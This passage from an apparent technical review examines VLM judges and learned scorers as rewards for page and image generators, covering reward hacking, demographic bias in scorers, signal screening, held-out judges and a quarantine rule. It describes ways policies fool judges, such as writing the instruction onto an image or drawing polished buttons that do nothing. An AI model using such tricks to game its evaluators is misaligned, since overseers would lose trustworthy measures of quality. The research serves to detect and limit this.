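These scores measure how similar pages are, but not whether the similarity harms anyone. A bakery with a good home page loses little if an unrelated bakery has a similar one. Similarity does more harm to a company that wants customers to recognise it, and to a public that sees the same cream background everywhere. A reward that scores each page separately can't detect this problem, because it only shows when pages are compared.

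### Whether rewards cause the sameness

The benchmark tested finished models, so it can't separate the effects of pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Pretraining and fine-tuning alone might explain the results. When a short brief leaves colours, fonts and layout open, a model fills the gaps with whatever was common in its training data. According to Pipeline Mag, researchers at the University of Washington and Microsoft blame this gap-filling, along with widely used web frameworks such as Bootstrap and Tailwind, but they took no measurements.

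Fine-tuning one model on another's output, as in WebGen-Agent, can add to the effect. In a parallel case from image generation, Sabour and colleagues suggest that FLUX.1 Schnell, a fast version of a larger generator, achieves its quality partly by producing less varied images. They attribute this to distillation, in which a model is trained to imitate another in fewer steps, rather than to a reward for looks.

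Rewards can also make a model's outputs less varied. Suppose a policy writes cream and blue pages equally often, the two are equally good, and the judge gives cream pages an extra half point. Even with a KL penalty of λ = 0.25, the formula used earlier for the invented award gives odds of e^(0.5/0.25), or about 7.4 to 1, in favour of cream, so 88% of the pages are cream. The same bonus applies to every brief, so the bakery and the law firm both usually get cream pages. In *Flow-GRPO*, images became much less varied when the model was trained on PickScore without a KL penalty.

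The average reward doesn't reveal such a loss. In a small experiment with points on a plane, Sabour and colleagues compared three ways of steering samples towards a zigzag pattern. After 500 steps, the average rewards were almost equal, at 0.971, 0.972 and 0.976. But only the method with the lowest average covered the whole zigzag, and the samples from the other two had collapsed into small clumps. The team could measure coverage because they knew the correct distribution, which a web developer doesn't know.

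GPT-6 Astra's designs differed most from those of the other models, at 0.646, but varied least from brief to brief, at 0.472. Training against a judge that strongly favours a particular style could have led the model to repeat one distinctive style across briefs, but so could fine-tuning on a distinctive set of examples.

A direct test would give the same briefs to one model before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning, and measure the variety each time. It would also need to vary the prompts, because the benchmark used default settings and no instructions to produce varied designs. In other work that Pipeline Mag describes, a design agent offered the same theme in all five runs, and having it propose options before choosing among them raised the average number of themes to 2.87. The model could therefore still produce at least some of the missing variety. On present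 evidence, visual rewards are a plausible contributor to the sameness of AI-made interfaces, but that sameness could have arisen without them.

### Demographic effects

The effect of a reward is easier to isolate if the generator stays fixed. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues kept three image generators fixed and used ReNO, a search that adjusts the random noise a generator starts from until the finished image scores higher. The rewards were preference scorers, plain CLIP and Aesthetic Score, so this part of the study didn't involve a VLM judge.

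One experiment used prompts that mentioned neither race nor gender, such as a photo of a doctor at work. For each prompt, the team found noise that produced a person of a particular group. They then optimised the image and had a classifier label the person again. As a control, they also optimised for fine visual detail, which they measured without any training data. The table shows how often the classifier labelled images of Asian, Black and Latino people as White after optimisation, averaged over the three groups.

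| Optimised for | Labelled White afterwards |
|---|---|
| HPS | 89.2% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% |
| CLIP | 36.2% |
| PickScore | 21.0% |
| Aesthetic Score | 19.9% |
| Fine detail (control) | 19.6% |

The control matters because about a fifth of the labels changed even without a learned reward, through side effects of the search or mistakes by the classifier. PickScore and Aesthetic Score barely exceeded that level, while HPS and ImageReward far exceeded it. Minimising HPS instead of maximising it changed only 25% of the labels, which is further evidence that the score itself drives the change. The developers of HPS had used a language model to remove bias from the prompts in its training data, but this evidently didn't prevent the effect.

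Optimising for PickScore caused a different problem. When prompts specified race and gender, it raised the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Kirstain and colleagues collected the votes used to train PickScore from anonymous users of a web app, so the increase may reflect a real preference among those users. A sexual image would still be a harmful response to a request for a photo of a woman holding a phone.

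These measurements came from classifiers rather than human raters. The race and gender classifier uses CLIP to compare images with photographs of people who had reported their own race and gender. HPS is also built on CLIP, so the search might have changed what CLIP detects more than what a person would see. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because ImageReward uses a different encoder and shows nearly the same shift. The published examples also show clearly visible changes.

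Abdel Magid and colleagues then scored sets of images that differed mainly in the race or gender of the person. HPS and ImageReward generally ranked images of White people highest, even for prompts with negative words such as "dishonest". For prompts about occupations, the scores tended to favour whichever gender holds most of those jobs. But in many female-majority occupations, the rewards scored male faces higher, and the reverse didn't happen in male-majority occupations.

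This second part of the study included VQAScore, which works much like a VLM judge. It asks a model whether an image shows what the prompt describes and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. VQAScore ranked images of White people above those of Black people for positive descriptions and below them for negative ones. The team didn't optimise any images for it. If the pattern carried over to training, the score would repeatedly favour images of White people when the prompt asked for a trustworthy doctor and images of Black people when it asked for a dishonest salesman.

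## Testing a judge before it becomes the reward

Hong and colleagues used only 202 labelled pairs of images to show that existing rewards often fail to penalise distorted objects. A developer can run tests like this before spending anything on training. The main difficulty is finding test outputs that resemble what training will produce. The resemblance matters because a judge can be accurate on ordinary outputs and still fail on the ones that optimisation selects.

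### Fidelity, accuracy, calibration and repeatability

Reward fidelity, the match between a proxy's ranking of outputs and the true objective's, can be written as a formula. Let s be the judge's score for an output and u its value to the intended users. For two outputs that answer the same request and that users value differently, let

F(D) = probability that s and u put the two outputs in the same order

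where D is the distribution the outputs come from. Accuracy is F for a single D, usually a fixed test set. High fidelity requires F to stay high as D shifts from the starting policy's outputs to the trained policy's.

Calibration measures whether a judge's confidence matches how often users agree with it. PickScore's formula, for example, predicts that users will choose the higher-scoring image in 73% of pairs whose scores differ by one point, and PickScore is well calibrated if they do. Doubling every score would raise the predicted share for those pairs to 88%. This would change the calibration but not the rankings, so fidelity would stay the same.

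A judge is repeatable if it gives the same output the same score each time. A program that scored pages by their share of white pixels would be perfectly repeatable but useless as a reward. But poor repeatability does reduce fidelity, because random changes in the scores put some outputs in the wrong order.

### Four tests for entry into the reward

*Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Choubey, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) turns such tests into a formal procedure for choosing reward signals. It starts with 26 candidate signals for training a small model to write landing pages. Software computes 16 of them from the rendered page, including text contrast and regular spacing. Two model judges grade the other ten, which are rubric dimensions such as layout and typography. One judge works from a screenshot and the other from code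 and measurements. Senior designers chose one page from each of a set of pairs without knowing where the pages came from, and these "golden pairs" served as the standard. A signal had to pass four tests to enter the reward, but one that failed could still be useful for evaluation.

A candidate signal passes the agreement test if it prefers the same page as the designers in at least 85% of the golden pairs whose scores differ by more than its noise floor. Excluding the other pairs is fair to specialised signals, since a contrast measure has no basis for choosing between two equally legible pages. But a signal that separates only 60 of 240 pairs and gets 51 of them right also reaches 85%, however it ranks the other 180. Differences below the noise floor still matter because GRPO uses all score differences.

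The pass mark is high compared with how often designers agree. On the app screens in DesignPref, a judge that gave every designer the same verdict could match individual designers at most about 75% of the time. A candidate judge can exceed 75% if the labels follow the majority preference or if the pairs differ more clearly. Passing is therefore good evidence that a judge can assess clear differences, but little evidence that it can assess close ones.

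The test of causal sensitivity breaks one design principle on a page and then repairs it. In at least 90% of these minimal pairs, the score must fall after the break and recover after the repair. This exposes signals that only correlate with good design. For example, a judge might prefer well-spaced pages only because they tend to have better photographs, so disrupting the spacing would not change its score. The two Qwen models that rated damaged pages in AUV-Bench would have failed, since their overall score stayed the same for more than 83% of pages. Claude Opus 5 would have narrowly passed the first half of the test, with 91.1%, when it saw both versions at once. The test covers only faults that somebody thought to introduce, and a judge can pass even if its score falls by a trivial amount.

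Trap pairs come closest to what happens in training. Each pair has one page built to game the candidate judge and one that designers prefer, and the candidate may favour the first in at most 20% of pairs. That limit is generous, because a policy can exploit the judge with one reliable trick. If the pairs cover five tricks equally, and one always works while the others never do, the candidate still passes. Reporting the failure rate for each trick would expose this problem, but the test would still miss tricks that nobody has thought of.

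The last requirement is stability. The judge should agree with itself at least 90% of the time when the page is rendered again, the window size changes slightly or the judge is called again. If disagreements come from independent random errors, 90% self-agreement implies such errors in about 5% of verdicts. This test doesn't detect consistent bias, so a judge that always overrates dark backgrounds would pass easily.

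Choubey and colleagues also measured how much reward a policy could earn without solving the task, a test that requires no new human labels. Three of their seven task types exceeded the limit they had set of 0.4 out of 1, with 0.41, 0.46 and 0.48. The worst was adapting a desktop page to phones, where an unchanged page still passed the functional tests. Counting only the tests that concern phones and other screen sizes removed this excess.

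### What passed and what failed

Seven of the 16 computed signals passed: text contrast, spacing scale, type scale, component consistency, hierarchy, responsiveness to screen size, and accessibility. Each corresponds to an explicit standard or to a fault that designers consistently name. Line length, palette discipline, the prominence of the main button, proximity, and alignment failed because they either agreed too little with the designers or favoured too many gamed pages.

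Token hygiene, the tidiness of the style names in the code, failed for a different reason. The designers judged what they saw, and style names don't appear on the page. Clean code may still matter to whoever maintains the site. An agreement test excludes anything the panel can't see, even if it's useful, so a panel that looks only at pictures would also be a poor standard for function.

Two further signals measured how far a page departs from common defaults and from the starting model's usual style. Unusual pages are not necessarily better, so these signals could not pass the agreement test either. A reward made only of admitted signals therefore does not directly discourage the sameness described earlier. The remaining signal, loading performance, was also not admitted.

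Six of the ten rubric dimensions passed: hierarchy, layout, typography, colour, responsiveness and accessibility. Copy (the wording), conversion (how well the page persuades visitors to act) and craft did not. Choubey and colleagues had too few golden pairs to test direction (how fully the page commits to a requested style).

Composition was the largest gap, with only one of its four computed signals admitted. The two model judges also differed most on layout, where the judge given the screenshot agreed with designers 14 percentage points more often than the judge given the code. The screenshot judge was 11 points ahead on direction, and the code judge was 7 points ahead on accessibility. On the other seven dimensions they were within 5 points of each other. For this kind of page, a screenshot seems to help mainly with judging the whole arrangement.

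Testing signals one at a time can also remove a signal that keeps another from being exploited. Making every gap on a page the same size raises the spacing-scale score. The protocol's designers had noted this exploit and expected the proximity measure to counter it, because proximity falls when all gaps are equal. Spacing scale passed its test but proximity failed, so the final reward included spacing scale without the measure meant to counter its exploit. Repeating the trap test on the final combined reward would show whether other signals make up for the loss of proximity.

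A model trained with the signals that passed screening won 60% of blinded comparisons with its starting model on unfamiliar tasks. However, no run used the rejected signals, so the screening may have contributed little to that result.

### How many pairs a test needs

For an agreement rate p measured on N independent pairs, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / N)

This is widest at p = 0.5. Setting it to 0.05 there and solving for N gives

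N = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 385

pairs for each dimension. With the 240 golden pairs that Choubey and colleagues had, the margin is 6.3 points at worst and 4.5 points near the pass mark. A measured rate of 85% is therefore compatible with true agreement of roughly 80% to 90%. If only 60 pairs exceed the noise floor, the margin near the pass mark grows to 9 points. A candidate whose true rate is exactly 85% passes about half the time, so with 26 candidates, luck probably decided some borderline cases.

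The formula assumes that the pairs are independent. If the same few pages appear in many pairs, or one designer makes most of the choices, the real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

### Cues that should not matter

Another kind of test changes something users wouldn't care about and checks whether the score moves. In *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied this test to 500 generated images. Eight VLMs scored how well each image matched its instruction, before and after a manipulation that left the picture's content unchanged, such as brightening the image, writing the instruction across it or drawing boxes around objects. The table shows average scores for indoor scenes, one of the two most susceptible categories.

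| Judge | Original | Brighter | Instruction written on image | Boxes around objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.78 | 1.83 | 1.89 | 2.01 |
| GPT-4o | 1.14 | 1.29 | 1.64 | 2.05 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 2.95 | 3.00 | 3.17 | 2.92 |

Writing the instruction on the image was the most reliable manipulation, raising the average score for every judge in every category. The clock with "4:45" on its face exploited much the same weakness.

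The evidence for the other manipulations is more mixed. Hwang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it raised a category's average score at all, and 23 of 34 attacks on GPT-4o succeeded. About 17 would have succeeded if the manipulations had only random effects.

Warning the judge hardly helped. The written instruction raised GPT-4.1-mini's scores by 5.8% under the normal prompt, by 5.3% when the judge was told to disregard superficial changes, and by 6.0% when it reasoned step by step. Comparing images in pairs did not solve the problem either. In four of five categories, images that had won no more often than their rivals began to win more often after the team manipulated them.

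These judges were supposed to assess only whether the image matched the instruction, so brightness was irrelevant. An aesthetic judge may be right to prefer a brighter picture, so a developer testing one needs cues that the intended users would ignore or dislike, such as a caption saying that the design has won an award. The developer also has to compare each cue's effect on the score with the usual spread of scores within a group, since even a small bonus can decide the order of nearly equal rollouts.

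Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, tested newer judges, which scored written answers to questions about images from 1 to 10. Some changes ought to lower the score, such as replacing the picture with a black one. If y is the original score and y′ the new one, the measure for these changes is the average of

max(y − y′, 0) / (y − 1)

which is 1 if every score falls to the minimum and 0 if none falls. Cases with y = 1 don't count. Other changes, such as altering the picture's appearance without changing its content, ought to make no difference. For those, the measure is the average of

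1 − |y − y′| / max(y − 1, 10 − y)

which is 1 if no score moves. High values are therefore good throughout the table.

| Judge | Picture replaced by black | Picture replaced by another | Appearance altered | Text added to picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.912 | 0.955 | 0.889 | 0.933 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.680 | 0.959 | 0.842 | 0.903 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.296 | 0.867 | 0.908 |
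| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.082 | 0.208 | 0.855 | 0.853 |

Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which supplied ReLook's reward, barely lowered its scores when the picture was removed. GPT-5.1 did only slightly better, so the weakness isn't limited to older open models. The test doesn't carry over directly to rendered pages, because the judges were grading text, which could often seem plausible without the picture. But ReLook's judge received the request and the code along with the screenshots, so it could have made the same mistake. A developer can check for this by giving the judge the right code with another page's screenshots. If the score stays the same, the judge is probably grading the code.

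The two columns on the right need a baseline. For an answer that originally scored 7, a value of 0.842 corresponds to an average change of about one point in either direction. Some of that change is random variation in the judge's scores, and scoring an unchanged copy a second time would show how much.

Judges that compare two outputs should also be tested for whether order affects their verdicts. Chen, Du and colleagues (2024), in *MJ-BENCH*, found that InternVL-Chat, an open VLM of the time, picked the image that better matched the prompt 75.8% of the time when it came first and 34.8% when it came second. This strong preference for the first position isn't visible in the average of 55.3%. Asking in both orders and treating contradictory verdicts as ties removes the preference from the reward but takes twice as many judge calls. It doesn't remove other biases, since Hwang and colleagues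 also used both orders and their manipulations still worked.

### Best-of-n as a rehearsal for training

A developer can find out what a judge selects for without training anything. The starting policy generates n outputs for each request, the judge picks the highest-scoring one, and people compare that pick with a random output for the same request, without knowing which is which. If the picks win more often as n grows, the judge is selecting for something people want. If they win at n = 4 but lose at n = 64, the judge is giving its highest scores to outputs that people like less than random ones.

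This saves human effort, since for 200 requests with 16 outputs each, the judge must give 3,200 scores but people make only 200 comparisons. Choubey and colleagues calculate that about 194 comparisons are enough to detect a true win rate of 60% four times out of five. Detecting a win rate of 55% equally often would take 783.

The KL divergence between the selected outputs and the starting policy's has a simple formula. Let x be the share of the policy's possible outputs that score lower than a given one. For a random output, every x between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The best of n has the density

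n · x^(n−1)

because any of the n outputs can win and the other n − 1 must score lower. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density over the winning outputs, which is log n + (n − 1) times the average of log x. That average is −1/n, so

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94, or 1.84. It rises slowly, to 3.17 for n = 64 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. The formula assumes that no two outputs tie, so selecting with a judge that gives only whole-number scores applies less pressure.

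In the earlier example, true reward peaked at a KL divergence of 7.4. Selection would need about 4,400 outputs per request to reach that divergence. The comparison is rough because selection and reinforcement learning use up KL divergence at different rates.

Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, tested this kind of selection on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The 398 prompts asked for particular objects, counts, colours and positions, so the labels concern correctness rather than looks. For each prompt, the VLM InternVL3.5-8B scored 16 images by its probability of answering "yes" when asked whether the image showed what the prompt described, and the highest-scoring image was selected. An image counted as acceptable only if two automatic judges both passed it. By this standard, 41.2% of single images and 58.8% of the VLM's picks were acceptable. Choosing from 32 images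 instead of 16 raised the VLM's rate only to 60.3%. At least one of the 16 images was acceptable for 75.6% of prompts, so the VLM often missed an acceptable image.

People also checked the picks, and their labels show why a second VLM can't replace human checks. A different VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, accepted 34.7% of the picks that people had marked as wrong, but only 18.8% of the wrong images from a version of the generator trained by reinforcement learning with another reward. It accepted 95.0% of the correct images from both sources. One VLM had ranked each wrong pick above 15 other images, so the pick's fault was probably of a kind that VLMs tend to overlook. Two other VLM judges, one from another family and one four times as large, made the same kind of error. The two sets of images came from different generators, so selection may not explain the whole gap.

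Rehearsal can also underestimate the effect of training. The second generator's reward was GenEval, an object detector with rules for counts, colours and positions. On the 258 prompts whose objects this detector could recognise, the automatic judges accepted 27.2% of single images from the original generator. That rose to 43.2% when GenEval picked the best of 16 images, and to 54.6% for single images from the generator trained on GenEval. One of the two judges worked much like GenEval and rejected too many of the original generator's images, so the real difference is probably smaller.

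Position prompts, such as those asking for one object to the left of another, give clearer evidence. People found a correct image among eight from the original generator for 51.9% of these prompts, while a single image from the trained generator was correct for 92.4%. Selection can only find what the starting policy produces. Training made some rare successes common, and it could do the same for a rare way of fooling the judge that never appears in a selection test with 16 outputs. A good result in such a test is therefore weaker evidence than a bad one.

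### Distances between reward functions

Theorists have tried to compare rewards without selecting or training anything. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a measure called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It first removes differences between two rewards that can't change which policy is best, such as a constant added to every score. It then computes the correlation ρ between the adjusted rewards and turns it into a distance:

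D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for perfect correlation, 0.22 for ρ = 0.9 and 1 for rewards that are exact opposites.

EPIC was designed for tasks with many steps, in which each action leads to a new situation. Writing a page can be treated as a single step, with the request as the situation and the finished page as the action. If no later rewards count, the adjustment reduces to

adjusted score = score − average score for that request

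which is the same subtraction that GRPO makes within a group. A developer could therefore collect judge scores and human scores for several pages per request, subtract each request's average and correlate what remains. This is a better statistic than an ordinary correlation across many sites, because a judge gets no credit for knowing that some requests lead to better pages than others.

EPIC also comes with a guarantee, which is harder to use. It limits the regret, meaning the true reward lost by optimising one reward instead of the other. In the single-step case,

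regret ≤ 16 · K · ‖R‖ · D

where ‖R‖ is the overall size of the true reward. K must be at least as large as the ratio between how often an optimised policy produces any output and how often the test distribution does. If the trained policy always writes a page that makes up one in a thousand of the test distribution, K is at least 1,000. With ‖R‖ = 1, guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 would then take a correlation above 0.9999999999. No panel of designers could establish that, and for pages that the test distribution never produces, there is no guarantee at all.

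*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) points out that an exact calculation of ρ needs the reward for every possible transition, so it is feasible only in small environments. For images or web pages, that would mean scoring every picture or page that could answer a request. A sample gives an estimate of ρ, but it will usually miss the rare outputs that optimisation pushes towards.

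Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, developed a family of distances with stronger guarantees. To compute one, they put each reward R into a standard form c(R), which removes differences that don't affect the ranking of policies. They then divide by its size n(c(R)), so that scale doesn't matter, and measure the distance between the results:

d(R₁, R₂) = m( c(R₁)/n(c(R₁)), c(R₂)/n(c(R₂)) )

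where m is an ordinary measure of distance. A small STARC distance limits the worst-case regret for any pair of policies, and a large one guarantees that some pair has substantial regret. Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC provides neither bound under their definition of regret. Gleave and colleagues had argued that no distance could give a lower bound in arbitrary environments. STARC avoids this objection by fixing the environment in advance.

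For a page or an image, it is easy to keep the environment the same, because rendering works the same way each time. Getting the true reward is harder, because both measures need it for outputs nobody has rated. Gleave and colleagues suggest that developers without a true reward could look for clusters of similar rewards learned by different methods, since larger clusters are more likely to be right. Agreement between VLM judges is weak evidence that they are right, because they can share the same errors.

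Even without the guarantees, these distances are useful because the distance from A to C can't exceed the distance from A to B plus that from B to C. This matters when a small, fast model replaces a slow judge. For the robot-video system in *ROBOALIGN-R1*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 98-million-parameter reward model to reproduce the scores of an 8-billion-parameter judge. If the small model correlated at 0.9 with the large one, and the large one at 0.9 with people, the two distances would add up to 0.45. The small model's correlation with people could then be as low as about 0.6. Wu and colleagues regularly retrain the small model on the large judge's scores for new rollouts, which keeps the two models close but doesn't bring either closer to people's judgements.

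### Whether benchmark scores predict training results

If a benchmark measured fidelity, the judge with the best score would usually train the best policy. Chen and colleagues tested this in 2024. Their benchmark tests judges on prompt alignment, safety and image quality, using pairs of images in which one is verifiably better, and tests for bias separately. They fine-tuned six copies of an older generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, each on a different judge's feedback, and had people rank the copies' images, with a lower average rank being better.

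| Judge | Alignment accuracy, ties wrong | Alignment accuracy, ties excluded | Alignment rank after training | Safety accuracy, ties excluded | Safety rank after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS-v2.1 | 47.3% | 70.1% | 2.35 | 41.3% | 2.39 |
| GPT-4o | 61.5% | 62.5% | 2.50 | 100.0% | 1.89 |
| Gemini Ultra | 67.2% | 69.0% | 2.54 | 95.1% | 1.64 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 57.1% | 55.9% | 2.62 | 78.9% | 2.10 |
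| GPT-4V | 66.1% | 67.0% | 2.68 | 97.6% | 1.94 |
| InternVL-Chat | 55.3% | 67.6% | 3.05 | 60.0% | 2.35 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the human rankings largely agree with the benchmark. They do agree on safety, where the rank correlation between accuracy without ties and success after training is 0.83. For alignment, the same correlation is only 0.31, or −0.14 if ties count as errors. HPS-v2.1, a preference scorer, had the lowest alignment accuracy of the six judges when ties counted as errors, yet the generator trained on its feedback came first in the human ranking. With only six judges, even the 0.83 could be partly due to chance. Claude 3 Opus's alignment figures are also inconsistent, because they show higher accuracy when ties count as errors, which is impossible.

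Accuracy that excludes ties may predict training results better, because a tie doesn't push the generator either way, while a wrong choice pushes it in the wrong direction. Reporting correct choices, ties and wrong choices separately is more informative than reporting a single accuracy.

The training method mattered too. The team mainly used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from a judge's choices between existing images, but also tried DDPO, a reinforcement learning method, with three of the judges. When people ranked the results of both methods together, the generators trained on GPT-4o's feedback ranked about equally, averaging 2.20 for DPO and 2.28 for DDPO. With Claude 3 Opus as the judge, the average rank was 3.00 for DPO but 5.17 for DDPO. A weaker judge's errors may therefore do more harm in reinforcement learning, though one case can't establish this.

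These judges are long out of date, but the AUV-Bench results for current models also give a reason not to rely on one score. Qwen3.7-Plus did well on designers' ratings but badly on damaged pages.

Visual-ERM was a useful reward even though it missed errors and did not score highly on a fixed test, while a high score did not ensure that the text reward models of Razin and colleagues were useful. A developer choosing between two judges would therefore learn more from testing them on a few hundred labelled pairs of the policy's own rollouts, including some selected by best-of-n, than from comparing the judges' ranks on a public leaderboard.

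## Detecting and limiting over-optimisation during training

Tests before training can use only outputs that already exist, and even heavy selection among them may not reveal over-optimisation. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), a study of text models, found that picking the best of up to 256 outputs never made the score from separate reward models rise and then fall, so it looked for that pattern in reinforcement learning instead. A developer therefore also needs to measure quality during training, and can't rely on the reward for this because it keeps rising while quality declines.

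### A judge outside the reward

A held-out judge is an evaluator, human or model, whose scores never enter the reward. The developer has it score the policy's outputs at regular intervals and compares its scores with the reward over time. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) did this for a text model that learned to answer medical questions from rubric scores. The training score and the held-out score rose together until about step 240, when the held-out score peaked at 31.2%. The training score kept rising to 72%, but the held-out score had fallen by step 600.

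*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a similar divergence. Between steps 320 and 460, the training judge's rating of a text policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while a separate judge's rating fell from 803 to 502. The two ratings use different scales, so only their directions are comparable. The paper cautions that the divergence does not prove that human-judged quality declined.

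Testing a policy on new requests does not replace testing it with a new judge, because a policy that had learned to fool the training judge would probably fool it on new requests too. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) tracked a text policy on requests left out of training, but scored them with the training judge. The scores rose along with the reward, which shows that the gains carried over to new requests. The paper acknowledges that it did not check the judge's reliability against humans or other judges.

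People are the most direct held-out judge, but consulting them often is expensive. Ten checks would take 1,940 comparisons at 194 per check, the number given earlier for a true win rate of 60%. Ten independent checks at the usual 5% significance level would also produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time, even if the policy had not changed. It is cheaper to run a model judge at every check and consult people only at a few fixed points, or whenever the model judge's scores stop rising.

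### The quarantine rule

Choubey and colleagues built this comparison into their training system for landing pages. Their training tasks come from small programs, each of which generates endless variations of one kind of task, such as repairing a page with bad spacing. For each program, the system tracks the average reward from the model judges and an average "canary" score from designers or a held-out judge. It quarantines the program if, over a set number of steps,

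slope(judge reward) > 0 and slope(canary score) ≤ 0

Training on that program's tasks then stops until a person has reviewed it, while training on the others continues.

Suppose that at four successive checks the judges' average score is 0.62, 0.66, 0.70 and 0.73, and the held-out judge's score is 0.55, 0.56, 0.55 and 0.54. The best-fitting straight lines have slopes of 0.037 and −0.004 per check. Training on this task stops for review because the reward is rising and the held-out score is not.

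A very small difference in scores can change the decision. If the last held-out score had been 0.56 instead of 0.54, the slope would have been 0.002 and training would have continued. Suppose each held-out average has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. A task whose true held-out score rises by 0.01 per check would still show a flat or falling line 13% of the time, and one whose score falls by 0.004 per check would go undetected about a third of the time. Both errors become less likely if more pages are scored per check, which costs more, or if the window is longer, which delays the alarm.

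Another option is to track the correlation between the proxy reward and the true score across individual outputs. *Better Call Reward* (2026) did this over about 15,000 reward calculations for a model that answered legal questions, and the correlation stayed near zero while the reward rose. This method needs a true score for each output, which is easy to get for questions with known answers but hard to get for web pages.

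Choubey and colleagues report no unresolved quarantines. They did not measure how the task-scheduling system that contains the rule affected designers' preferences, so it is unclear how much the rule helped.

They also monitored the gap between visible and hidden checks. While working on a page, the policy could run a tool that tested a changing selection of measurements, such as contrast and spacing, with lenient pass marks. Hidden graders later applied the full set with pass marks specific to the brief. If the tool gives higher scores than the hidden graders on the shared measurements, and the gap is growing, the policy is learning to satisfy the tool. The gap reached 0.06 on familiar kinds of task, which the team attributes to the tool's availability throughout training. However, the hidden graders compute the reward, so they are not held-out judges. Training can exploit their errors even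 if the policy never sees how they work, and this gap would not reveal it.

### When both judges miss the same fault

The quarantine rule works only if the held-out judge detects what the training judge misses. Suppose a policy learns to draw polished order buttons that do nothing, and both judges see only screenshots. Both scores rise while the pages get worse, so the rule doesn't flag a problem and the developer gets false reassurance from the second score. In the earlier breakdown of a score into quality, shared error and VLM-specific error, changing the VLM removes only the VLM-specific error.

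*GRPO-Guard* trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium using *Flow-GRPO*'s method, with PickScore as the reward, and measured the results with three scorers not used in the reward. After 1,020 steps, HPSv2 had risen from 0.293 to 0.329, ImageReward from 1.06 to 1.40 and UnifiedReward, a VLM, from 3.31 to 3.46. Yet the generator produced almost the same face from every random starting point, and bodies had distorted proportions. The scorers rated one image at a time, so they could not detect the repeated faces.

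The same three scorers did reveal a problem when the generator was trained with GenEval's object checks as the reward. Their average fell to 0.84 of the original model's level. A held-out judge can therefore detect one kind of failure but miss another.

Agreement among many judges helps less than it seems to. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, reward models and judges from five model families broadly agreed, which makes it unlikely that the results depend on one family's quirks but doesn't rule out errors common to all five. A better complement to a screenshot judge is an evaluator that uses different evidence, such as an agent that clicks the buttons, a measure of how much the outputs vary, or people using the pages.

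### What the screened reward achieved

Choubey and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model. For each task, it could take up to 20 steps to edit the code, build the page and read a written description of the rendered page, but it never saw the image. The reward combined functional tests, the measurements and rubric questions that had passed screening, and comparisons among the eight rollouts in each group.

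On unfamiliar kinds of task, designers preferred the trained model's page to the starting model's in 60.0% of 400 blinded comparisons (95% interval 55.1% to 64.7%), so the improvement is probably real but may be modest. The trained model also won 55% of 200 comparisons against the starting model with an automatically improved prompt, which is compatible with no difference. Much of the benefit came from being able to revise pages with its tools. Without them, the trained model kept only 35% of its gain on the team's overall index and scored the same as a model trained to write each page in one go.

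Distinctiveness, which measures how much pages for different briefs differ, fell from 0.47 to 0.454. It was the only one of seven success criteria that the model missed. In tasks that asked for a particular artistic direction, 80% of the reward came from model judges, and Choubey and colleagues blame the drop on those judges' preference for a central taste. This result compares the model before and after training, which the benchmark of finished models did not do, but the drop is small and has no stated margin of error. With the improved prompt, which asked for an explicit direction, the untrained model reached 0.532, so it could produce more varied pages, but the training did not encourage it to.

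The trained model scored 78.4 on OpenDesign, up from 75.0 before training. AesCoder's 4-billion-parameter model, which Xiao and colleagues trained mainly on GPT-5's scores for screenshots, reached 81.9. GPT-5 also scores OpenDesign, with the same instructions, so some of AesCoder's 3.5-point lead may come from having learned GPT-5's quirks. The lead could also mean that a screenshot judge's scores train a model better than a carefully screened set of signals does.

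The two models also started from different levels. AesCoder already scored 78.1 after fine-tuning on example pages, so reinforcement learning added 3.8 points, compared with 3.4 for Choubey and colleagues' model. The screened reward thus raised the benchmark score almost as much as training on the benchmark's own judge did. (Choubey and colleagues don't name their judges, so GPT-5 may have been among them.)

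Some of AesCoder's lead could still reflect better design. In the screening tests, seeing the screenshot helped a judge most with layout, so screenshots may have helped AesCoder learn something about composition that the screened reward left out. OpenDesign can't separate these explanations, but a blinded human comparison of the two models' pages could.

### KL penalties, clipping and early stopping

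A KL penalty is easy to add, but it can remove much of the benefit of training. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, trained Stable Diffusion 3 with *Flow-GRPO*'s method. PickScore rose from 21.70 to 22.82 without a penalty, but only to 21.84 with one, an eighth of the gain. When the reward was for rendering text correctly, accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.91 without a penalty and to 0.80 with one. *Flow-GRPO* reported equal task scores with and without a penalty, so the outcome depends heavily on the penalty's weight. Mao and colleagues found that a large weight restricts learning and a small one does not prevent reward hacking.

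A low KL divergence is not a sign of safety either. In *Better Call Reward*, the divergence was only about 0.007 by step 45 of 476, but accuracy on 84 test questions had already fallen to 33%, from 50% at step 15. This fits the theoretical point that a policy can adopt a common trick without moving far from the reference policy.

Clipping, the limit on how much one update can change a probability, can also fail unnoticed. *GRPO-Guard* traces this to the many steps in which image generators turn noise into a picture. At each step, the ratio ρ between the new and old probabilities has a built-in bias. The average of its logarithm is

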